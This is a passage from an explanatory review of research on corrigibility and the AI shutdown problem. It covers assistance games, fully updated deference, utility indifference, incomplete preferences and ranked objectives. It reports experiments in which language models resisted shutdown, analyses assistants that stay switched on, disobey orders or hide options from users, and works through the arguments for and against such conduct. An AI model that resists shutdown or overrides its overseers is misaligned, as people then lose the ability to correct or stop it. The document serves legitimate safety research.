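| Full manual | 1 or 7 | 27% or 0.1% | 3.862 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.928 |

Messages don't help here, because neither player has private information to share. A person who never made mistakes would do equally well with either document. The result also depends on how reliable she is, since the full manual is better when β is below about 0.78.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but the numbers in the example come from a different effect. Under the Boltzmann formula, the person makes more mistakes when she learns that little is at stake, so the example is only as convincing as that formula.

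The table summarises which remedies work:

| Reason to interfere | If both players can communicate freely | If the person plays optimally |
|---|---|---|
| To signal what the assistant knows | Disappears | Can remain |
| To find out what she wants | Disappears | Disappears |
| To spare an error-prone chooser | Can remain | Disappears |

### Why information still never hurts

The software example seems to contradict Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. If the person knows only that some versions are missing from the list, she has less information than before. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work, she can tell from the shortened list which ones do, which she couldn't tell from the full list.

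A second definition of interference applies to policies. An assistant's policy interferes if another policy would affect the world and the immediate reward in the same way but leave the person better informed, assuming she knows which policy the assistant follows. Every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, without this kind of interference. If a more informative policy exists, the assistant can switch to it, and the person can ignore the extra information and act as before, so the reward stays the same.

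This argument holds only if the person can play her part in an optimal pair. It doesn't cover the person who simply picks the machine she likes best or the one who makes Boltzmann mistakes. In those examples, the assistant's best policy interferes under both definitions.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still assign correct probabilities to what is going on. Interference makes her less certain without misleading her. But a person who assumes the display is accurate would wrongly believe that there is a GPU machine.

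### How much to hide

Hiding something to send a signal also destroys information. To study this trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing one of five products. Each product has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second quality of some or all of the products. The assistant can hide up to four products, and its best choice is to hide those with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5. The person then makes a Boltzmann choice among the rest, based only on the first quality.

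A short calculation gives the exact average reward in three extreme cases:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees everything it can, person never errs | Assistant sees everything it can, person chooses at random | Assistant sees nothing, person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

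The simulations, with 30,000 trials for each setting, covered the cases in between and showed the same pattern. When the assistant could see the second quality of two products and the person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. The assistant gained more by hiding products when it could see more, and gained nothing when it had no private information.

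The simulated person never asks why a product is missing, and the assistant cannot recommend products. Real assistants usually can, which would remove much of the reason to hide them.

### Choosing between reward and control

In the file-deletion game, an assistant that must always ask earns 1, and an assistant free to maximise reward earns 7/4. Within the model, the person has no reason to prefer the assistant that must ask, because the payoff includes everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that a real payoff function may leave out part of what she wants, and then her control over the assistant has a value that the model doesn't include.

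Suppose old code on version 2.0 does serious damage, worth −10 to her, but the assistant still uses −1. If it runs old code without asking, they now lose at least 0.5 on average. If it always asks, she refuses every time and they lose nothing.

Better communication can reduce the conflict. If the assistant says which code it has, it earns 2 by always asking, which is more than it could earn by acting alone. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell users when they are interfering with what users see, and let users override the interference. In the software example, the list could end with a note that three incompatible versions are hidden, with a button to show them. But the gap between what the person and the assistant see may widen as assistants do more work on their own. Emmons and colleagues expect people to observe less and less of that work directly.

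A question can itself be a warning, but only if the person understands it as one. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf will collapse, which the operator can't see. A fast grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is unsafe, so she values the grab at

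$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$$

If the operator treats the robot's question as routine, she will approve. Asking would then only lower the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If she knows that the robot asks only about unsafe shelves, she will stop it when it asks. Even if the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that she minds such damage, this arrangement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more on average than never asking.

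The harm in this example is partly due to the model, which doesn't let the robot cancel the grab itself. But asking every time also has a drawback. A question warns the operator only if the robot doesn't ask about sound shelves too, so an assistant that asks about everything has to state its reasons for concern separately.

A designer who wants the assistant to defer even when deferring lowers the reward has to make deference a separate aim. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the assistant five aims: waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these aims, with weights chosen so that doing the task better can never make up for failing to wait.

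In the file-deletion game, the assistant would score 1 for waiting and −1 for acting, a difference of 2. With old code, acting raises the average task reward by 1.5, from −0.5 to 1. If we consider only these two aims, the assistant waits when 2 times the weight on waiting exceeds 1.5 times the weight on the task. Nayebi's theorem requires larger gaps between the weights so that the assistant waits in every one-round game with payoffs below a fixed limit, whatever each player knows.

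Such an assistant no longer has exactly the same objective as the person, so this departs from assistance games. It defers because its designer has rewarded deference, and it would defer even if it were certain of what the person wants. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An assistant can defer perfectly and still do harm on average if the person approves bad actions, and an assistant can be beneficial without deferring.

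Nayebi's guarantee that the person does not lose on average requires two assumptions. The person must switch the assistant off whenever she judges, from what she knows, that stopping it is better than letting it act, and switching it off must be harmless on average. Under these assumptions, deference limits the damage but may still sacrifice some reward. If the assistant in the file-deletion game can only ask, the players earn 1 instead of 7/4. If it can also send messages, its aim of doing the task well gives it a reason to tell her which code it has, and they earn 2.

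## What remains of deference once the assistant has learned

In the off-switch game, an assistant defers because the person knows something that it doesn't. But the point of an assistance game is that the assistant learns what she knows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on the website Arbital that its deference is therefore temporary. He called this the problem of fully updated deference. The argument runs as follows:

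1. The assistant defers because it is unsure what the person wants and her decision would tell it more.
2. The more it has already learned about her goal, the less her next decision can tell it.
3. When further evidence is no longer worth collecting, the assistant acts on its best estimate of her goal, right or wrong. It doesn't have to be certain, because it simply averages over the doubts it cannot resolve.
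4. A capable assistant can foresee all this. Even while it is unsure, it may prefer to stay on and learn instead of letting her switch it off.

Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, illustrates the last step with a machine that makes office supplies. A garden works just as well. Suppose an assistant believes that the person wants vegetables, roses or a lawn, with equal probability. If it plants the right thing, the garden is worth 10 to her, and otherwise nothing. She could make a garden worth 6 on her own. The assistant starts digging vegetable beds, and she runs for the off switch. It concludes that she wants roses or a lawn, at even odds, and compares its options:

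| What the assistant does | Value by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Keeps digging vegetable beds | 0 |
| Picks roses or a lawn at random | 5 |
| Plants half of each | 5 |
| Lets her switch it off and do the garden herself | 6 |
| Stays on, finds out which she wants, then plants it | 9 |

The 9 includes a discount for one step of delay (γ = 0.9). Without the last option, the assistant would let her switch it off even though it is the better gardener, but it prefers to stay on when that option is available.

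If she does want roses or a lawn, staying on is better for her too. But she may have run for the switch because birds are nesting in the long grass, and any planting would leave her 50 worse off. If the assistant never considered that possibility and was unsure only which of three other goals was hers, it still calculates 9 for staying on, and she loses 50.

### How obedience falls

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how learning changes a robot's obedience. In each round of the paper's model, a person orders an action, sometimes the wrong one, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot estimates her goal from all her orders so far and does what is best according to that estimate. Its *obedience* is the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows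 every order.

Suppose the person in the kitchen orders coffee or tea every morning, and names the drink she wants 73% of the time. The assistant starts by treating the two drinks as equally likely to be the one she wants. Each morning it serves whichever drink she has ordered more often, counting today's order, and if the two are tied, it serves today's order.

| Morning | Chance that it follows her order | Chance that it serves the drink she wants |
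|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 73% |
| 3 | 80% | 82% |
| 11 | 74% | 95% |
| In the long run | 73% | 100% |

An assistant that always obeyed would serve the right drink 73% of the time forever. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that the best possible assistant follows every order only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, once its estimate has converged on her true goal, it follows her orders only when they are optimal. It gains most by disobeying people who often give wrong orders, though it also learns more slowly from them.

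So far, the assistant's disobedience has helped her. Now suppose she orders coffee ten mornings in a row, and then her doctor tells her to give it up. From then on she orders tea. The assistant assumes that her goal never changes, so it treats the new orders as mistakes and serves coffee for nine more mornings.

Milli and colleagues simulated a related error, in which the robot has the wrong list of things the person might care about. Each round offered ten actions, and the person's true goal depended on ten features of those actions. Robots with extra, irrelevant features on their list were more obedient than robots with the right list, and still earned more than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some earned less than the always-obedient robot. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features instead of too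 few.

It also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten rounds in the experiment. For each order, it checks whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first it received. A robot that adopts whichever goal best explains the evidence should nearly always pass this check, because a first order has no earlier orders to conflict with. If the robot often fails, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this rule raised the reward of robots with missing features and did not lower the reward of the others after the trial period.

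### A sign error

The test can also fail. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It sees the person order "the action" every time, concludes that its model predicts her perfectly, and stops obeying. If the good action is shutting down, she can never shut the robot down.

Carey's main example involves a similar fault in the reward function. An assistant chooses between a safe plan, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows the risky plan's value, and the assistant can learn it from her orders. But in one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the assistant believe that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54.

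The faulty assistant is as uncertain as the working one and updates on her orders in the same way. But it rates the risky plan higher in both cases, so none of her orders can change its choice. In 5% of games the formula is wrong and the risky plan is harmful, which lowers the average by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other games can raise it by at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so she loses on average whatever she does.

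Letting her order a shutdown halfway through the risky plan doesn't help, because the faulty assistant treats this order as more evidence about a question that no longer matters to it. The outcome changes if the designer hard-codes the assistant to obey the shutdown order. She can then order the safe plan and shut down any assistant that starts the risky one:

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

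Hard-coding fails again if the assistant can find a way around the point where the order takes effect, because the faulty assistant does so and the average is negative.

The sign error example shows that uncertainty protects the person only against mistakes that are on the assistant's own list of possibilities. The example is extreme, since the error makes the assistant pursue exactly what harms her, and many smaller errors would do less damage. The off-switch theorem assumes that the list and the prior are right, but Carey objects that people need an off switch precisely for cases where something has gone wrong. He asks for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify on its own, that overrides the rest of the system, and that the assistant has some reason to keep even if its prior and reward function are faulty.

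### Parents and toddlers

Rohin Shah accepts that a fully informed assistant will stop obeying, but he doesn't see this as a fault. Parents who want the best for a furious toddler don't kill themselves when it wishes they were dead. In the same way, an assistant that really knows what a person wants serves her better by sometimes refusing her.

He also defends the assistant's final state, in which it pursues a single estimate of her goal. People distrust machines with fixed goals because they expect designers to leave things out, but an assistant would collect far more information before settling on a goal. If it had a billion years to be useful, spending a thousand of them learning one more fact would take a millionth of that time. This would be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the remaining time.

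This defence applies to an assistant with the right list of goals and the right model of how people behave. Shah says that nobody knows how to specify either correctly, and that the margin for error may be narrow. But he doubts that a small error could easily lead an assistant to conclude that people don't mind being murdered, because there is so much evidence that they do.

In Carey's example, the working assistant and the faulty one both believe they know better, and both have reasoned correctly from what they were given. A person whose assistant ignores her therefore cannot tell from the refusal which one she has, a problem the comparison with parents leaves out. She needs the off switch to work in both cases, even if that means she sometimes stops an assistant that was right.

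### Can the final estimate be badly wrong?

In an exchange with Yudkowsky in Alexander's essay, Stuart Russell denies that learning would leave the assistant with a terrible goal. He says it starts from a weak prior, converges gradually, and acts cautiously or asks permission along the way. It could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. If they excluded the true goal but included one that differs from it by 0.1%, Russell says, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve without the assistant.

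That depends on what the 0.1% measures. Suppose outcomes are worth between 0 and 100, and the assistant's estimate of each is off by at most 0.1. The outcome it rates highest is then at most 0.2 worse than the true best. But the 0.1% could also mean that the estimate omits one of the thousand things a person cares about. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation shows that optimising an incomplete description of this kind can lead to arbitrarily large losses.

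Yudkowsky replies that the assistant stops looking for evidence when it expects to lose more by collecting it than it would gain, which can happen well before it is certain what people want. He expects that for any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down, the average of the goals the assistant still considers possible would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He does not prove this in the exchange, and Russell does not propose a prior that would avoid it.

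Russell also argues that learning a goal does more than move the problem up a level. Similarly, someone who cannot work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in her head makes real progress by writing down an algorithm and proving it correct. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he adds that if the rule contains a mistake, the resulting assistant will not let anyone correct it. Even a perfect rule would only remove the need to switch the assistant off, without ensuring that people could do so.

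Alexander doesn't take a side between Russell and Yudkowsky. He thinks they disagree about whether an AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want. Russell's argument works if it couldn't, and Yudkowsky's works if it could.

### A prior that stays broad

Designers might instead try to keep the assistant from ever finishing its learning, for example by having it assume that the goal can change over time. If the kitchen assistant thinks there is a 5% chance each night that the person's taste has changed, ten orders for coffee leave it only 92% sure that she will want coffee the next morning. After the doctor's advice, it serves tea on her third order instead of her tenth.

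Another way is to keep some probability on rare disasters. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an emphatic request to stop is good evidence that something terrible is about to happen, so even a confident assistant would have reason to comply. To put numbers on this, suppose that an assistant sees a one-in-10,000 chance that its plan would cause a disaster worth −10,000, and that the plan is otherwise worth 10. It expects carrying on to be worth about 9. It also thinks that the person would press an emergency button 90% of the time before a disaster and 0.1% of the time otherwise. If she presses it, the probability of disaster rises to

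$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.001} \approx 8\%$$

Carrying on is now worth about −817, so the assistant abandons the plan. It had been 99.99% sure that the plan was harmless, but her signal still changed its decision because the possible harm was so large. An assistant can learn a person's everyday preferences and still defer to her in cases like this.

But Yudkowsky's argument allows for remaining doubt. If the assistant thinks it can resolve the doubt, it has a reason to stay switched on and investigate, as in the garden example; otherwise it averages over the possibilities and acts. The block-building robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* was never certain which shape the person wanted, and it still completed the wrong one. In the emergency example, the assistant drops the plan but may refuse to be switched off while it looks for a safer one.

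A broad prior is also hard to build. A real assistant can only approximate Bayesian reasoning, and Carey points out that the approximations could contain the same errors a broad prior was supposed to guard against. If the disaster has zero probability in the assistant's model, pressing the button cannot raise that probability. Thorstad accepts that an agent could still resist if it were badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them, but he thinks those who expect this need to argue for it.

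### Utility indifference

Some researchers have looked for designs in which the assistant stops even if it is sure that stopping is a mistake. The earliest is *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed and Nate Soares and colleagues examined in *Corrigibility* (2015). Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent with one reward function for normal work, $U_X$, and another for shutting down safely, $U_Y$. Pressing a button changes which one applies. Without further safeguards, the agent will try to control the button, since it can usually expect more reward under one function than the other.

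Armstrong's remedy is to add a payment $c$ to the reward after the button is pressed:

$$c = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_X \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_Y \mid a]$$

Suppose normal work can bring the agent a reward of 100 and a safe shutdown can bring 1. Adding 99 when the shutdown button is pressed makes both cases worth 100, so the agent gains nothing by preventing the press or causing it. This doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain about the goal.

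But an indifferent agent also has no reason to protect its shutdown button. In Carey's version of the scheme, a tiny change in circumstances determines whether the person keeps control. The agent allows a shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if it would gain slightly by doing so, perhaps because it has another use for the hardware.

The minus sign in the formula causes more trouble if the agent can make plans that affect later payments. Suppose it does something that would turn a safe shutdown into a disaster worth −50. The payment rises from 99 to 150, and the total is still 100. Damaging its own ability to shut down therefore never lowers its total, and an agent that can rewrite its code has no reason to keep the shutdown function.

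A variant drops the payment and gives the two cases fixed weights, such as 75% for "not pressed" and 25% for "pressed", whatever the agent does. The agent can then buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent values the ticket as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

Later work repairs some of these faults under stronger assumptions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that stops an agent from resisting changes to its goals and gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break the layer.

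### Incomplete preferences

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about why it is hard to ensure that an agent can be shut down. Under fairly weak conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient such an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later. To avoid this, a designer has to build an agent that violates at least one of the theorems' conditions.

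Thornley proposes giving the agent *incomplete preferences*. Someone indifferent between coffee and tea will choose the coffee if it comes with a biscuit, but someone with a *preferential gap* between the two drinks may still prefer neither. Thornley's agent has preferences between two possible histories only if they are equally long. It tries to do well in however many steps it gets, but no amount of extra reward makes it prefer a longer run to a shorter one. It therefore has no reason to put off a shutdown, even if it is certain it could do more good by staying on.

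Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave in this way. The agents collected coins in small grids, where stepping on a button made the game last longer. The researchers rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in the time available and for varying how long the game lasted. They measured the variation by its entropy:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} P(L = l)\, \log_2 P(L = l)$$

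Here $L$ is the length of the game. Neutrality is highest when every available length is equally likely. The agents learned to score close to the maximum both for neutrality and for coins relative to the length of the game.

The second score does not measure what the agent gives up. Suppose a short game can yield at most one coin and a long one at most 100. A neutral agent plays each length half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100. Both get the maximum score, because each collects all the coins it could in the time it had. Thorstad calls the difference a "safety tax" and argues that it can be arbitrarily large, since staying on longer is often the right thing to do. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

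### Ranked objectives

Nayebi gives his assistant five ranked aims, the first of which is to wait for the person's decision. His theorem guarantees that the assistant waits whenever it can, even when the action is trivial. A household robot built this way would ask before rinsing a plate, unless its designers exempted some actions from approval.

The guarantee also has to survive errors in training, since a real system would learn its five aims from data. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the assistant acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible with probability at most

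$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

Each margin Δ is how much more the assistant loses by breaking a rule than it could gain. The two errors are how far its plan falls short of the best one and how far its learned objective is from the intended one. With margins of 3 and errors of 0.01, the bound is 5%. But $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error over every possible history, so the theorem guarantees little when a learned objective is accurate on average but badly wrong in one rare situation.

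Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, under a condition that is very hard to meet. Every margin must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weighted aims' maximum values, where $\gamma$ is how much the assistant values the next step relative to the present one. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is at most the weight on that aim, which is less than a quarter of the sum because the three aims ranked above it have larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, and an assistant that discounts the future that steeply could hardly carry out a long task.

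Another problem is that attackers might rewrite the assistant's aims. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible altered assistant, whether it will ever break the rules. But an efficient randomised check is possible for a fixed and limited number of steps.

### A stop command above the task

In their December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe assistant needs a stop command that outranks everything else, because uncertainty and incomplete preferences are not enough. These incomplete preferences are the person's own, as when she can't choose between comfort and price, whereas Thornley wants to build incomplete preferences into the agent.

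They treat shutdown as part of an assistance game and first show what goes wrong if the value of being off doesn't depend on what the person says. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10. If being off is worth less than 10, the assistant avoids shutdown, and if it is worth more, the assistant seeks it, whether or not she has asked. The value of being off therefore has to depend on her instruction. She prefers the assistant off when she says "shut down" and on otherwise.

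A fixed bonus for complying is still not enough, because with a bonus of 1,000, the assistant would ignore her for any task worth more than 1,000. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the assistant first compares its options by whether they respect the stop command and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can then make up for evading a shutdown. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean, because one value is infinitely larger than another.

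An infinite difference in value causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. An assistant with a strict ranking would choose a plan that ruins the task if that plan lowered the chance of interfering with the stop command by one in a billion. Almost any action could affect the command slightly, so the task might never influence the choice. Designers could tell the assistant to ignore differences below some threshold, but they would have to choose the threshold. Nayebi's finite weights avoid this problem but assume a limit on how much the task can be worth. Benavoli and colleagues also note that it is hard to learn from preference data that the value of shutdown depends on the instruction.

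Telling a language model to rank its instructions this way has had mixed results. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to comply, so some of the apparent resistance may have come from confusion.

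*ShutdownMod* (2026), whose authors include Thornley, offers a way to test newer models than these on ordinary work. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's task. The agent can check a digital signature on the request, which makes it easier to tell an agent that refuses to stop from one that doubts who is asking. One reason agents gave for not complying was that they put the task first.
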